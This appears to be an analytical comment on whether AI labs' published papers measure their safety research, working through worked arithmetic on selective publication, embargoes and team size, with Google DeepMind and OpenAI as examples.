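Another commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* argued that no public data could answer Finke's question. Labs rarely publish research that would help competitors improve their best models, so safety makes up more of what they publish than of what they do. In terms of odds (the ratio of safety work to everything else), the relation is

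published odds = true odds × (share of safety work published / share of other work published).

A lab that runs 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects a year devotes 10% of its projects to safety. If it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others, readers see 10 safety papers and 18 others, and safety appears to make up 36% of its research. Changes in publication policy can then push the published share in either direction:

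| | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | Published safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 10 | 18 | 36% |
| Lab publishes half as much capabilities work | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Lab publishes only a fifth of its safety work | 4 | 18 | 18% |
| Both changes | 4 | 9 | 31% |

The lab does the same research in every row. In the last row, the two changes nearly cancel, so a stable published share doesn't show that publication policy stayed the same.

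Withholding even a modest share of papers can distort the published figures. Strauss and colleagues classed 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI as safety and reliability research, against 12% of the universities' papers. The companies may have devoted a larger share of their research to safety, but the figures would look the same if both groups devoted 12% of their papers to it and the companies withheld 28% of their other papers.

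Google DeepMind's publications are also misleading because the company does much more science unrelated to chatbots than the other labs do, and it can publish that work without helping its rivals. All of this counts as non-safety research, so Google DeepMind looks less concerned with safety than a lab that works only on language models and keeps most of its results secret. Finke also warned against comparing Google DeepMind's index of papers directly with the front-page blog posts of OpenAI and Anthropic.

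### Safety work that never becomes a paper

Labs withhold safety research too. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and a paper on resisting attacks may help attackers. Researchers may also not want the trouble of writing a paper. The work most closely tied to products seems especially hard to find in public. Companies run filters and moderation systems on a huge scale, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on such practices in their database.

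Google DeepMind has become more restrictive about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Staff found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in a product, as much safety research does. The company said it remained committed to publishing, but Finke had heard from safety researchers there that it was getting harder to obtain resources or permission to publish.

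An embargo can temporarily lower a lab's publication count even if every paper is eventually published. If a lab finishes 40 papers a year at a steady pace and, starting in January, holds half of them back for six months, 10 of that year's papers will appear the next year. The count falls to 30 in the first year and returns to 40 in the second.

In their July 2026 update, Shah and Farquhar say that their safety team at Google DeepMind now focuses "more on landing things in production", meaning that it puts more effort into getting safety methods into the systems Google runs. The team has not published most of its work on developing safeguards. It also has not yet published its recent experiments on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a weaker judge can supervise them, although these experiments take up most of its oversight researchers' effort.

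The team still publishes. The same update lists more than 20 papers, reports and software releases from about two years, including a roadmap for AI control. Delaney and colleagues had found no lab papers on control. They had predicted that labs would take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising, and they were right about Google DeepMind, at least.

The update is the team's own account and doesn't give the share of its time spent on unpublished work before and after the change. But it explains why papers have become a poorer measure of the team's effort. A study of a new method usually ends in a paper, while getting the same method to run in Gemini may take many engineers and produce one paper about the lessons learned or none.

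### What a falling count could mean

The number of safety papers from a lab depends on how many safety researchers it has, how much of their time goes into research that could become a paper, and how many of the finished papers it releases. Suppose that each researcher finishes one paper per year of such research. A team of 20 that spends 80% of its time on it and releases three quarters of the results publishes

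20 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 12

papers a year. If the team doubles to 40, spends half its time on product work and releases half of its papers, it publishes

40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 10.

A lab's count of safety papers could fall by a sixth while its safety staff doubled, or it could fall by the same amount because the lab dismissed a sixth of the team. The papers alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

Google DeepMind's generative AI papers fell steeply in 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company was holding work back for competitive reasons and turning towards its Gemini products. A loss of staff is a less likely explanation, because a talent analysis that Nolan describes shows its research and engineering staff growing by roughly 27% a year since 2022, and its safety team was growing even faster in 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues also saw a marked acceleration in the companies'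 safety papers on alignment and testing, despite the general decline in publication.

OpenAI had the opposite mismatch, with its safety share of publications rising by Finke's measure while McAleese's estimate of its technical safety staff fell. Either the staff estimate is too low, or a smaller team published more, or safety posts became a larger part of what the company was willing to put on its blog.

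A lab's count can also miss safety papers that its staff help outsiders write. Delaney and colleagues include a paper led by a university student only if the lab puts it on its website, even if a lab researcher proposed the idea. A lab that moved from writing papers to mentoring could therefore seem to be withdrawing from the field.

A fall in publication is still harmful, because other labs can copy a published safeguard and outside researchers can look for its faults. If Google DeepMind improves Gemini's safeguards but doesn't publish the method, Gemini's users benefit, but a nonprofit can't test it and a smaller developer has to reinvent it. A falling paper count is weak evidence that a lab is doing less safety work, but much better evidence that the rest of the field is getting less from the lab's work.
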